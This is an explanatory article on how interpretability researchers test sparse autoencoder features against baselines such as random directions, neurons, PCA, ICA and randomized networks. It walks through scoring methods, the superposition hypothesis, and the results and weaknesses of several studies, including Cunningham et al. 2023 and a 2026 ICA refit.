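# Random-direction, PCA, ICA and untrained-network baselines for dictionary features

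## What a baseline for a dictionary feature has to rule out

A large language model is a neural network, nearly always a transformer, that predicts the next piece of a text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers called its activations, and later layers work only from those numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what the numbers represent.

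Since 2023 the standard tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Many entries have a plain description. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports one for Arabic script and another for DNA sequences, both found in a small model. Researchers call such entries features and often treat them as concepts the model has learned.

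A readable description of a feature does not establish that the network learned it during training. Text contains many describable patterns before any network processes it, and a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries has many chances to match some of them. So researchers also run the same tests on baselines that lack the property they want to claim. The baselines for SAE features are random directions, two older statistical methods (principal and independent component analysis), SAEs trained on transformers with random weights, and SAEs with some parts frozen at random values.

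### Activations, directions and superposition

One token's activations form a point in a space with one dimension per activation. A direction in that space is a set of weights, one for each activation. The sum of the activations multiplied by their weights measures how far the point lies along that direction. A single neuron is the direction with one weight at 1 and the rest at 0. Researchers most often record activations from the residual stream, the running vector to which each transformer layer adds its output.

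We need dictionaries because most neurons don't stand for a single concept. One neuron in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. This works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present on any one token. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using tiny networks that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the features were always present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent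 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring corners of the pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour and about −0.81 on the other two corners. A unit that outputs zero below some threshold can discard these false readings while only one feature is present. But if both neighbours of a corner are present at once, the corner reads 0.62 even though its own feature is absent. Elhage and colleagues call these false readings interference, and sparsity keeps them tolerable because few features are present at once.

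The number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the dimension of the space. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes superposition as the regime in which active features are far fewer than neurons, neurons far fewer than features, and features far fewer than the possible patterns of active features. That large language models work this way is still a hypothesis, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their toy-model result carries over to real networks.

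The field does not agree on what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues considered defining it as any function of the input, any property a person can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the third definition, but not strongly. Much of the trouble with SAE evaluation arises because the usual tests measure whether a person can describe a feature, while the claim people want to make is about what the network learned.

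### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is an attempt to run the superposition picture backwards. Given only the activations, it has to find the directions, and the few strengths, that would add up to them. Take one activation vector $x$ with $d$ numbers. In the plain version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their point of comparison, an encoder turns $x$ into $n$ strengths $z$:

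$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

A decoder then turns the strengths back into an approximation of the original vector, written $\hat{x}$:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + W_{\text{dec}}\, z$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one hidden unit, or latent. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either inactive or fires at some positive strength. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when latent $i$ fires, column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction, and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. The equations don't require row $i$ and column $i$ to match, so one can freeze either matrix at random values and still train the other.

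Training adjusts the weights to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second adds up the strengths of all the latents. The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily the second term counts. Since every bit of firing costs something, the cheapest solutions leave most latents at zero.

The penalty has a side effect, which is that it shrinks the strengths of the latents that should fire. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets all others to zero:

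$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$$

The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, and $k$ fixes how many latents fire on each token, a count known as L0.

The ratio $n/d$ is the expansion factor. Bricken and colleagues tried values from 1 to 256 on a layer of 512 neurons, so their largest dictionary had 131,072 latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a factor of 32 on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. This gives 73,728 latents, of which 160, or about 0.2%, fire on each token.

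The usual measure of how well the reconstruction works is explained variance:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert_2^2\right]}$$

An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average activation vector. A high value doesn't show that the SAE has found the right directions. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ can reconstruct everything perfectly, because its latents cover the whole space densely, yet it has no interesting structure. Real SAEs are far smaller, but adding entries to a dictionary still makes a low error easier to get.

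### Scoring a description

Nobody can read tens of thousands of latents by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2, and then score those descriptions. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline on the same idea for SAE latents, and the score it produces is the autointerpretability score.

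The pipeline runs the model over 10 million tokens of text and records where each latent fires. For each latent, it picks 40 snippets of 32 tokens, marks the firing tokens, lists their strengths, and prompts a language model for a short description of what they have in common. A language model then uses the description, without the firing record, to predict where the latent fires in a set of test snippets.

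There are several ways to run that last step. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, gives the example of a latent that fires on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". A description that said only "the word stop" would be too broad.

Simulation is the original method of Bills and colleagues. The scoring model predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real strengths, with 0 at chance. In detection, the scoring model gets whole snippets and judges whether the latent fires anywhere in each one. In fuzzing, it gets snippets with certain tokens marked and judges which snippets are marked correctly. For the example latent, "please don't *stop* now" is marked correctly and "please don't stop *now*" is not.

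Detection and fuzzing results are often reported as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the scoring model gives a randomly chosen positive example higher confidence than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if two firing snippets get confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and two silent ones get 0.7 and 0.1, three of the four possible firing-silent pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Other studies report plain accuracy, so two autointerpretability scores may not be the same quantity.

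Suppose a latent fires on some uses of "stop" but not on bus stops or stop signs, and its description is "the word stop". Korznikov and colleagues test each description on 50 snippets where the latent fires and 50 random ones where it doesn't. This description gets all 50 firing snippets right, and because random snippets seldom contain "stop", it gets nearly all of those right too. If one of them does contain the word, the score is 99 out of 100. If the random snippets were replaced with 50 about bus stops and stop signs, the same description would score 50 out of 100, no better than chance. Fuzzing also misses the error when the wrong markings fall on other words in the firing snippets, because "the word stop" still identifies the right token there. Gao and colleagues made the same criticism of simulation scoring, and they expect the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their latents become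 more specific.

The scores agree partly with human ratings, but they are noisy. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 descriptions against the texts, and the rank correlation with those ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reran the pipeline on the same latents, changing one ingredient each time. When only the random sample of snippets from the same corpus changed, the ten best latents under simulation or detection overlapped with the previous ten best about as much as chance would predict. Mean scores were more stable, but on the small model Pythia-160M the mean simulation score still ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the corpus.

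The score of a single latent means little, so comparisons need to average over many latents. The baseline also has to go through exactly the same pipeline as the SAE, because much of the difference between a baseline score from one paper and an SAE score from another may come from the pipelines.

Another kind of test starts from the concept instead of the latent. Sparse probing trains a simple linear classifier to predict a labelled property of a text, such as its language, from at most $k$ units. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) applied it to neurons, and SAEBench, the common benchmark suite for SAEs, applies it to latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that high accuracy at small $k$ means a few latents correspond to the concept.

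### What a good score leaves open

A good autointerpretability score shows that a latent's firing pattern can be described. It doesn't show that training produced the pattern or that the network uses it, though people usually want to claim both.

Bricken and colleagues found a latent that "Arabic script" describes well, since Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which it fires and only 0.13% of the training tokens. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, so the model was using it. Neither result shows that the latent came from training. Arabic characters reach the network as different tokens from English words, so a network with random weights would also give them different activations, and an SAE could in principle pick that up. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that an SAE might represent structure in the data that is irrelevant to the network's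 function. Testing whether the latent came from training requires a network without that training, which they made by shuffling the trained weights.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that SAEs on untrained networks often scored close to those on trained ones, and they argue for making this comparison routine.

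A feature can also have a confident explanation without the causal effect it describes, or a clear causal effect without a high explanation score. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports that even the most confident GPT-4 explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model output words about reputation when it is active, but its detection score is only 0.6 because the texts that activate it have no simple common property. A filter on autointerpretability scores would presumably remove it.

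### The precedent from saliency maps

Computer vision researchers ran into this problem some years earlier. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered for a classifier's decision, and people judged these maps largely by whether they looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, from the output layer down, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed. Maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same however much of the network was random, so they depended little on what the classifier had learned. The team also retrained the classifiers on shuffled labels as a further test.

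"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" found that an edge detector, which uses no model or training data, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. A good description of an SAE latent may likewise reflect the input and very little else.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the images used. On tasks designed so that each image contained several objects but only one determined the label, both Guided BackProp and plain gradients passed. Similarly, SAEs from a trained network and a random one might score the same on ordinary web text, where simple patterns are common, but differently on text where a good score requires capturing harder patterns.

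### The four controls

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the activations vary along them. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applies independent component analysis (ICA) to language models. It first centres and whitens the activations, which gives every direction zero mean and the same variance, then rotates the axes until the values along them are as far from Gaussian as possible. The intuition is that a direction that responds to a few contexts and stays near zero elsewhere has a spiky distribution, while a random mixture of many things looks Gaussian. Neither PCA nor ICA can return more directions than the space has dimensions, so both start with a much smaller dictionary than an SAE.

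| Control | What stays fixed | What becomes random or gives way | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Trained network, its activations, text, scoring | The dictionary's directions | Any direction in these activations would score as well |
| PCA or ICA | Trained network, its activations, text, scoring | Nothing becomes random; high-variance or non-Gaussian directions replace the SAE's | Simple statistics of the activations already give equally good features |
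| Randomized transformer | Architecture, text, SAE training recipe, scoring | The network's weights | Text and architecture produce the pattern without training |
| SAE with frozen parts | Trained network, its activations, dictionary size, sparsity, training of the other parts | The decoder directions or the encoder's detectors, at or near random values | A large sparse dictionary scores this well without learning the frozen part |

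A baseline rules out an alternative explanation only when the SAE clearly outscores the baseline. If the scores are similar, the metric doesn't support the claim, but the feature may still be genuine. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs came close to fully trained ones on several standard benchmarks, and they present this as a criticism of the benchmarks, not a verdict against SAEs.

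Random networks are also built in different ways. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each trained weight matrix. Heap and colleagues drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and in one variant they kept the trained embeddings, the table that gives each token its starting vector. A network with trained embeddings has learned something about words, so a tie with it is less damaging to a claim about training than a tie with a network that has learned nothing.

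Even if a dictionary feature beat all four baselines, that would not show that the network uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the feature's latent in the running network and check whether the output changes as the feature's description predicts.

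## Scoring random, neuron, PCA and ICA directions in a trained model

The baselines that need the least compute keep the trained network unchanged and replace only the dictionary. The new dictionary can consist of random directions, single neurons, or PCA or ICA components.

Researchers were already arguing about whether a random direction is any less meaningful than a neuron ten years before anyone scored an SAE.

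### Neurons against random directions

Researchers often work out what a neuron in an image classifier responds to by looking for something shared by the images that activate it most. For neuron $i$, these are the images $x$ with the largest $\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$, where $\phi(x)$ is the layer's activation vector and $e_i$ has a 1 for that neuron and 0 everywhere else. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) replaced $e_i$ with a random vector $v$ and looked at the top images again.

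Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activate single neurons with those that most strongly activate random directions, both in a network that reads handwritten digits and in AlexNet, a photograph classifier. Judging by eye from a few rows of images, they found that the top images for a random direction looked as closely related as the top images for a neuron. One random direction in the digit network, for example, picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

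In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured how well individual units match labelled concepts. They assembled images in which people had labelled the regions showing each of about 1,200 concepts, such as lamps, wheels and colours. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%. Then, for every concept, they divided the area shared by the marked and labelled regions by the area covered by either. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if this ratio was above 0.04, and a layer's interpretability was the number of different concepts its units detected.

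Randomly rotating a layer of 256 units in an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, so that each new axis was a random mixture of the old units, reduced the number of detectors by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller falls. If most directions were equally meaningful, the number should have stayed about the same, because a rotation destroys no information and a later layer could undo it without changing the network's behavior. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) repeated the experiment on two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and interpretability dropped in both.

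These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies used different tests. Szegedy and colleagues checked whether a direction's few top images have something in common, while Bau and colleagues checked whether all the places where the direction is strongly active match one labelled concept. A direction that responds most to wheels, and almost as much to faces and windows, passes the first test but can easily fail the second.

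In language models, the top examples for nearly any direction can appear to share a pattern. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used BERT, an earlier language model from Google, to compute a vector of 768 numbers for each of 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and novels. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern. Each set was the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences drawn at random, and the annotators did not know whether the sentences were top or random ones.

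Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons (80%), in 27 of the 33 from random directions (82%), and in only 4 of the 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences (14%). The patterns for neurons and random directions were about equally strong, covering on average 6.8 and 6.9 of the ten sentences, respectively.

The patterns also changed with the source of the text. For neuron 221, the top Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, while the top sentences from one of the Wikipedia collections were about historical events and began with a date. The top sentences from the novels matched neither pattern. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

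Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to come from the same neighbourhood and share something. Each source of text also fills its own region, so the neighbourhood at the far end of a direction differs between sources. With sets this small, the two-point gap between neurons and random directions is not meaningful, but near-equality would be surprising if top examples were good evidence that a neuron has its own meaning.

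Researchers can also search for directions that score well. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes how Bills and colleagues did this in GPT-2 XL. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 write an explanation and simulate the activations, moved the direction to raise its correlation with the simulation, and repeated the process. In layer 10, neurons scored 0.147 on average, while the directions found this way averaged 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of neurons. The procedure does not check whether the network uses these directions.

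### Principal and independent components

PCA starts from the covariance matrix of the activations. With $n$ activation vectors $x_i$ and their mean $\mu$, this is

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top$$

and the variance along a unit direction $v$ is $v^\top C v$. The first principal component is the $v$ that makes this largest. The second makes it largest among the directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. Together they are the eigenvectors of $C$, so one matrix decomposition $C = V\Lambda V^\top$ yields them all.

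PCA can fail to find features in superposition because it requires perpendicular directions, and those features are not perpendicular. Suppose a two-dimensional space holds two features that fire independently, vary by the same amount, and point 60 degrees apart. The first principal component lies halfway between them and responds equally to both. The second responds positively to one and negatively to the other. Neither component corresponds to a feature, even though the space has enough dimensions for both.

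ICA can handle this case. Its whitening step is

$$z = \Lambda^{-1/2}V^\top(x-\mu)$$

Variance can then no longer favour one direction over another, so ICA looks instead for perpendicular unit directions $w$ in the whitened space, each of which makes the quantity

$$J(w) = \big(\mathbb{E}[G(w^\top z)] - \mathbb{E}[G(\nu)]\big)^2$$

as large as possible. Here $\nu$ is a standard Gaussian variable and $G$ is a fixed curved function, so $J$ measures how far the values along $w$ are from Gaussian. Liu and Han use $G(u) = \log\cosh u$, which grows slowly enough that a few extreme tokens don't decide the result. In the example with two features, whitening turns the pair into perpendicular directions, so ICA can return each feature separately as long as their strengths aren't Gaussian.

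PCA and ICA find at most one component per dimension, because a space of $d$ dimensions can have only $d$ perpendicular directions. The residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, has 512 dimensions. If the model represented 5,000 features there, the two methods would miss or merge at least 4,488 of them.

### Why random directions look Gaussian

The standard measure of how heavy-tailed the values along a direction are is excess kurtosis. For values $a$ with mean $\bar{a}$,

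$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(a-\bar{a})^4]}{\big(\mathbb{E}[(a-\bar{a})^2]\big)^2} - 3$$

The fourth power makes rare, large values dominate the numerator. Subtracting 3 makes $\kappa$ zero for a Gaussian. With $G(u) = u^4$, the ICA quantity $J$ equals $\kappa^2$.

A feature that fires with strength 1 on 1% of tokens and is 0 on the rest has mean 0.01 and variance 0.0099. The firing tokens are 0.99 above the mean and contribute $0.01 \times 0.99^4 \approx 0.0096$ to the fourth central moment, while the other tokens contribute almost nothing. Dividing by $0.0099^2$ gives a kurtosis of about 98, so the excess kurtosis is about 95.

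If 1,000 such features are independent and have equal weight, the excess kurtosis of their sum is that of one feature divided by 1,000, or about 0.095. A histogram of the sum would look Gaussian because of the central limit theorem.

A random direction is a mixture of this kind because it overlaps a little with every feature. Its unequal weights make the result slightly less Gaussian. If the weights follow a Gaussian distribution, the figure triples to about 0.29.

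Even a direction that points exactly along one feature picks up interference from the others. With 1,000 other such features pointing in random directions in 512 dimensions, the interference has about twice the variance of the feature itself, which lowers the excess kurtosis along the feature's direction from 95 to about 11. That is still nearly 40 times the value for a random direction, so searching for heavy tails can in principle find the features.

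Features in a real model aren't independent, so how close activations along random directions are to Gaussian has to be measured. Liu and Han drew 32,768 random directions per layer in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They scaled every activation vector to the same length, which matters because a few tokens with very large activations can produce heavy tails by themselves, and then computed the excess kurtosis of each direction over a million tokens. Random directions stayed close to Gaussian in all three models.

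A near-Gaussian direction can still have describable top examples, as the BERT experiment shows, but it should differ from a sparse feature among the examples below the top ones. The tokens with clearly positive values on a sparse feature are mostly the ones where the feature is present, while on a random mixture these tokens come from many unrelated features, so no short description will cover them.

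### The 2023 comparison

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) compared the scores of SAE features with those of random directions, single neurons, PCA and ICA, using 150 features from each method. They trained the SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, which has six layers, numbered 0 to 5. The neurons here are the individual coordinates of the residual stream. Each SAE had 1,024 latents, twice the number of dimensions in the residual stream, and used the same directions for encoding and decoding.

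To score a feature, they measured its activation on 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and took the 20 fragments where it was most active. GPT-4 read five of these and wrote a description of the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the description to simulate the feature's activations on ten other fragments, five from the top 20 and five drawn at random from those where the feature's activation varied. The score is the correlation between the simulated and actual activations over all 640 tokens. This is called top-and-random scoring.

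Even the SAE's scores were modest. The first five latents in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The latent that scored 0.55 was described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'". The one that scored −0.11 was described as "actions performed by a subject or object", which predicted slightly worse than chance.

Some low scores result from poor descriptions. In the group's early runs, one SAE latent scored 0.38 with a description about the dollar sign, but it also fired on £ and €. A description that covered currency symbols in general would presumably have scored higher.

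In the early layers, the SAE's latents scored far above every baseline, but their lead shrank with depth. In layer 4, ICA scored about as well as the SAE, and in layer 5, the last layer, the SAE was barely better than the baselines.

Cunningham and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline. SAEs may work less well in late layers, or the scoring may fail there because late features are often easier to explain by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. For example, they found a latent in layer 5 whose direction raises the probability of closing parentheses. A description based only on the input has to cover every situation in which a parenthesis might be about to close, such as dates, acronyms and asides. The second explanation is plausible, but it doesn't support the claim that late-layer SAE features are more interpretable than ICA components, which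 would have the same problem.

The residual-stream neurons were no more interpretable than random directions. This is less surprising than it would be for the image classifiers. A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately gives a network some reason to align concepts with neurons, and the residual stream has no such nonlinearity. However, in the early runs on layer 2 alone, the neurons had scored well above random directions, and other researchers have found that transformers store some information along the residual-stream coordinates. Still, outscoring residual-stream neurons is mostly equivalent to outscoring random directions.

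The neurons in a transformer's MLP layers follow a nonlinearity and are a harder baseline to beat. Cunningham and colleagues still found many latents that scored higher than these neurons, but they had trouble training the SAEs. In some dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents fired often enough to be scored.

The SAE's larger dictionary doesn't explain its lead. Cunningham and colleagues also trained SAEs of different sizes, including one with half as many latents as dimensions, and their scores were similar. The smaller dictionaries reconstruct the activations less accurately, but their latents are about as easy to describe.

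ICA scored best among the baselines. The paper's explanation is that interpretable features have heavy tails, which ICA looks for directly. The evidence for this is weak. Across SAE latents from all layers and five dictionary sizes, the correlation between a latent's score and the excess kurtosis of its activations was 0.24 in the paper's text and 0.15 in its table. Even at 0.24, kurtosis would account for less than 6% of the variation in scores. The correlation with skew, a measure of how lopsided the distribution is, was 0.19 in the text and 0.20 in the table. The correlation with variance was only 0.02, which is consistent with PCA's weak results.

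### Whether the scoring favoured the SAE

A comparison like this can mislead if the scoring method favors one kind of direction. There are several ways this could happen, and Cunningham and colleagues checked some of them.

Top-and-random scoring pools two very different groups of fragments. Suppose a direction's activation averages about 8 in each top fragment and about 1 in each random one, with a standard deviation of 1 within each fragment. A scoring model that predicts 8 for every token in the top fragments and 1 for every token in the random ones has zero correlation with the activations within any single fragment, but a correlation of 0.96 over all ten fragments together.

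In the early runs on layer 2, some directions stayed highly active throughout passages made up mostly of numbers, and the description "numeric values, sequences, and lists" was enough to get a high score. Pooling the top and random fragments put the SAE at a disadvantage in those runs. Its latents scored no better than the neurons on the pooled fragments, but they beat every baseline on the top fragments alone and on the random fragments alone.

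Cunningham and colleagues recomputed the scores in their published comparison using only random fragments. All the scores fell sharply, but the SAE's latents still consistently scored higher than the baseline directions, especially in the early layers. They think this check probably understates the SAE's lead, because its latents fire on less of any given fragment than the baseline directions do.

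However, the pipeline skipped any feature whose activation varied in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments, which probably helped the SAE. This rule never removes a random direction, because a random direction gives a different value for nearly every token. It can remove SAE latents that almost never fire, and nobody knows how those would have scored.

The larger worry is that an SAE latent has a threshold and a plain direction doesn't. A PCA component is active everywhere on one side of a plane through the origin. An SAE latent has a learned offset, in practice always negative, so it fires only when the activation lies far enough along its direction. This removes most of the interference. Perhaps any direction would score well with a threshold.

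Cunningham and colleagues tested this by letting only the $K$ most active PCA or ICA components fire on each token, where $K$ was the average number of latents active in an SAE on the same layer. This accounted for only a small fraction of the SAE's lead. In the early runs, they also gave random directions and neurons a negative offset of similar proportions, but the top-and-random scores did not noticeably improve.

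These controls apply the same simple rule to every direction. This is more than the main comparison did but less than an SAE does, because training sets a separate threshold for each SAE latent. Later experiments gave the baseline the same advantage by combining random encoders with learned thresholds.

The comparison also put ICA at a disadvantage. ICA converges slowly, yet it ran on about 4 million activation vectors, while PCA used as much data as the SAEs. The ICA runs used a standard implementation that, according to Liu and Han, is brittle on language-model activations. The layer 4 scores may therefore understate what ICA can do.

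### Patching the activations

High scores show that people can describe the features. To find out whether the network also uses them, Cunningham and colleagues turned to a larger model, Pythia-410M, and a task in which it must identify who receives something. In their example, Alice and Bob go to a store, Alice gives someone a snack, and the sentence stops just before the recipient's name, which should be "Bob". They wanted to make the model answer as if the sentence had said "Vanessa" instead of "Bob", while changing as few features as possible.

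The procedure is called activation patching. They ran the model on the sentence with Vanessa and saved how strongly each feature was active at each token. Then they ran it on the sentence with Bob, and at one layer replaced the residual-stream vector $x_i$ at token $i$ with

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_{i,j} - c_{i,j})\, f_j$$

where $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $c_{i,j}$ is its strength on the original sentence, $\bar{c}_{i,j}$ is its strength on the sentence with Vanessa, and $F$ is the set of features they chose to change. An automated search put the features in order of usefulness, averaging over 50 sentences. They measured success by the KL divergence between the patched model's predictions and its predictions on the sentence with Vanessa. The KL divergence is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they move apart.

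In layer 11 of the 24-layer model, the SAE's features needed fewer changes and smaller edits to the activations than principal components did to reach a given KL divergence. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the benefit comes from sparsity.

Changing SAE features can't fully reproduce the other sentence's activations, because some of the difference between the two sentences is in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The sparser the dictionary, the larger that part. PCA components span the entire space, so changing all of them reproduces the other sentence's activations exactly.

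This test is better evidence that the model uses a direction than any description score, because it changes the running network and measures the output. However, it covers one narrow task, and its only baselines are PCA and the non-sparse autoencoder. It omits ICA, the strongest baseline on the description scores, and random directions.

### A replication on Gemma 2

*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) makes a similar comparison on larger models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Chen, Cao and colleagues used publicly released SAEs for MLP activations and tested how the models recall facts, with prompts such as "The official language of Republic of Ingushetia is". For each fact, they kept the features whose activation exceeded 30% of the maximum.

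They computed a simulation score like that of Cunningham and colleagues, with GPT-4o mini as both the describer and the predictor. They also computed the proportional drop in the probability of the right answer after setting the selected features to zero. A fall from 0.50 to 0.11, for example, is a drop of 0.78.

On Gemma 2 9B, the SAE's features had an average score of about 0.64 and an average drop of about 0.78. ICA was again the strongest baseline, but the SAE's score was about twice ICA's and its drop was about 1.3 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared the methods on the whole dataset, so every difference was statistically significant, and the size of the gaps is more informative. They report it as Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A value of 0.8 or more is conventionally considered large.

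| SAE compared with | Score, Gemma 2 2B | Score, Gemma 2 9B | Probability drop, 2B | Probability drop, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 1.64 | 2.09 | 2.94 | 3.81 |
| PCA | 1.29 | 1.27 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| ICA | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

The order is the same in every column, with ICA closest to the SAE and random directions furthest away. This agrees with the 2023 result, which came from models many times smaller. On the smaller model here, the SAE and ICA differ so little in probability drop that a better ICA baseline might close the gap.

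The study's weaknesses make its agreement with other work less reassuring than it looks. Each score rests on six text samples, three on which the feature is highly active and three random ones, so it is noisy and open to the same pooling problem as top-and-random scoring. The probability drop is also biased. To remove a feature, Chen and colleagues reconstruct the activation vector from the remaining features, put the reconstruction into the model, and compare the result with the original model. The reconstruction is imperfect even with every feature included, so some of the drop would occur if they removed nothing. A complete set of perpendicular random directions can reconstruct the vector exactly and would add no such drop, so part of the SAE's lead over random directions on this measure may come from reconstruction error.

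The description of the baselines is also inconsistent. According to the appendix, ICA and the random directions each had four times as many components as the space has dimensions. Standard ICA can't return that many. The appendix also specifies that the random directions are perpendicular, but a space can't have more perpendicular directions than dimensions. It lists training settings for an SAE with a sigmoid activation, while the main text describes pretrained SAEs of a different type. Without the code, it's unclear what the ICA baseline was, so its second place behind the SAE is weak evidence about how well ICA can do.

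## ICA refitted and tested again in 2026

In *ICA Lens*, published in June 2026, Liu and Han argue that researchers underestimated ICA because the standard software fits language-model activations badly. They wrote a new fitting procedure and ran it on the residual streams of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Experts then labelled a sample of the components, and Liu and Han compared the components with public SAEs on two SAEBench tests.

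### Getting ICA to converge

The usual algorithm, FastICA, starts from a set of perpendicular unit directions in the whitened space. It repeatedly updates each one,

$$w_j \leftarrow \mathbb{E}\big[z\tanh(w_j^\top z)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[1-\tanh^2(w_j^\top z)\big]\,w_j$$

and after each round it makes the whole set perpendicular and of unit length again. To decide when to stop, it compares each direction with the one from the previous round:

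$$\mathrm{LIM}_j = \Big|\,1 - \big|w_j^{\text{new}} \cdot w_j^{\text{old}}\big|\,\Big|$$

$\mathrm{LIM}_j$ is 0 if the direction has not moved or has only flipped its sign. The standard rule accepts a fit once the largest $\mathrm{LIM}_j$ is below $10^{-4}$, so no direction turned by more than about 0.8 degrees in the last round. On raw activations from a million tokens, only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed.

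Liu and Han scaled every activation vector to the same length before fitting, as they did when measuring the kurtosis of random directions. They also added a fallback rule that accepts a layer when 95% of its components have settled and flags the rest as unstable. The strict rule rejects a whole layer if even one of its 768 components oscillates. The table gives the number of GPT-2 Small layers that each combination accepted.

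| Activations | Strict rule | With the 95% fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 2 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Scaled to equal length | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

If a layer still fails, they halve the number of components and refit, repeating this until the layer passes or only 16 components are left.

Passing the rule shows only that the algorithm has settled, so its directions may still be wrong. On scaled activations, ICA passed the strict rule at 9 layers with 1,000 tokens but only 8 with a million. With 1,000 points in 768 dimensions, ICA can nearly always find directions on which one or two tokens stand out, and these directions reflect the sample more than the model.

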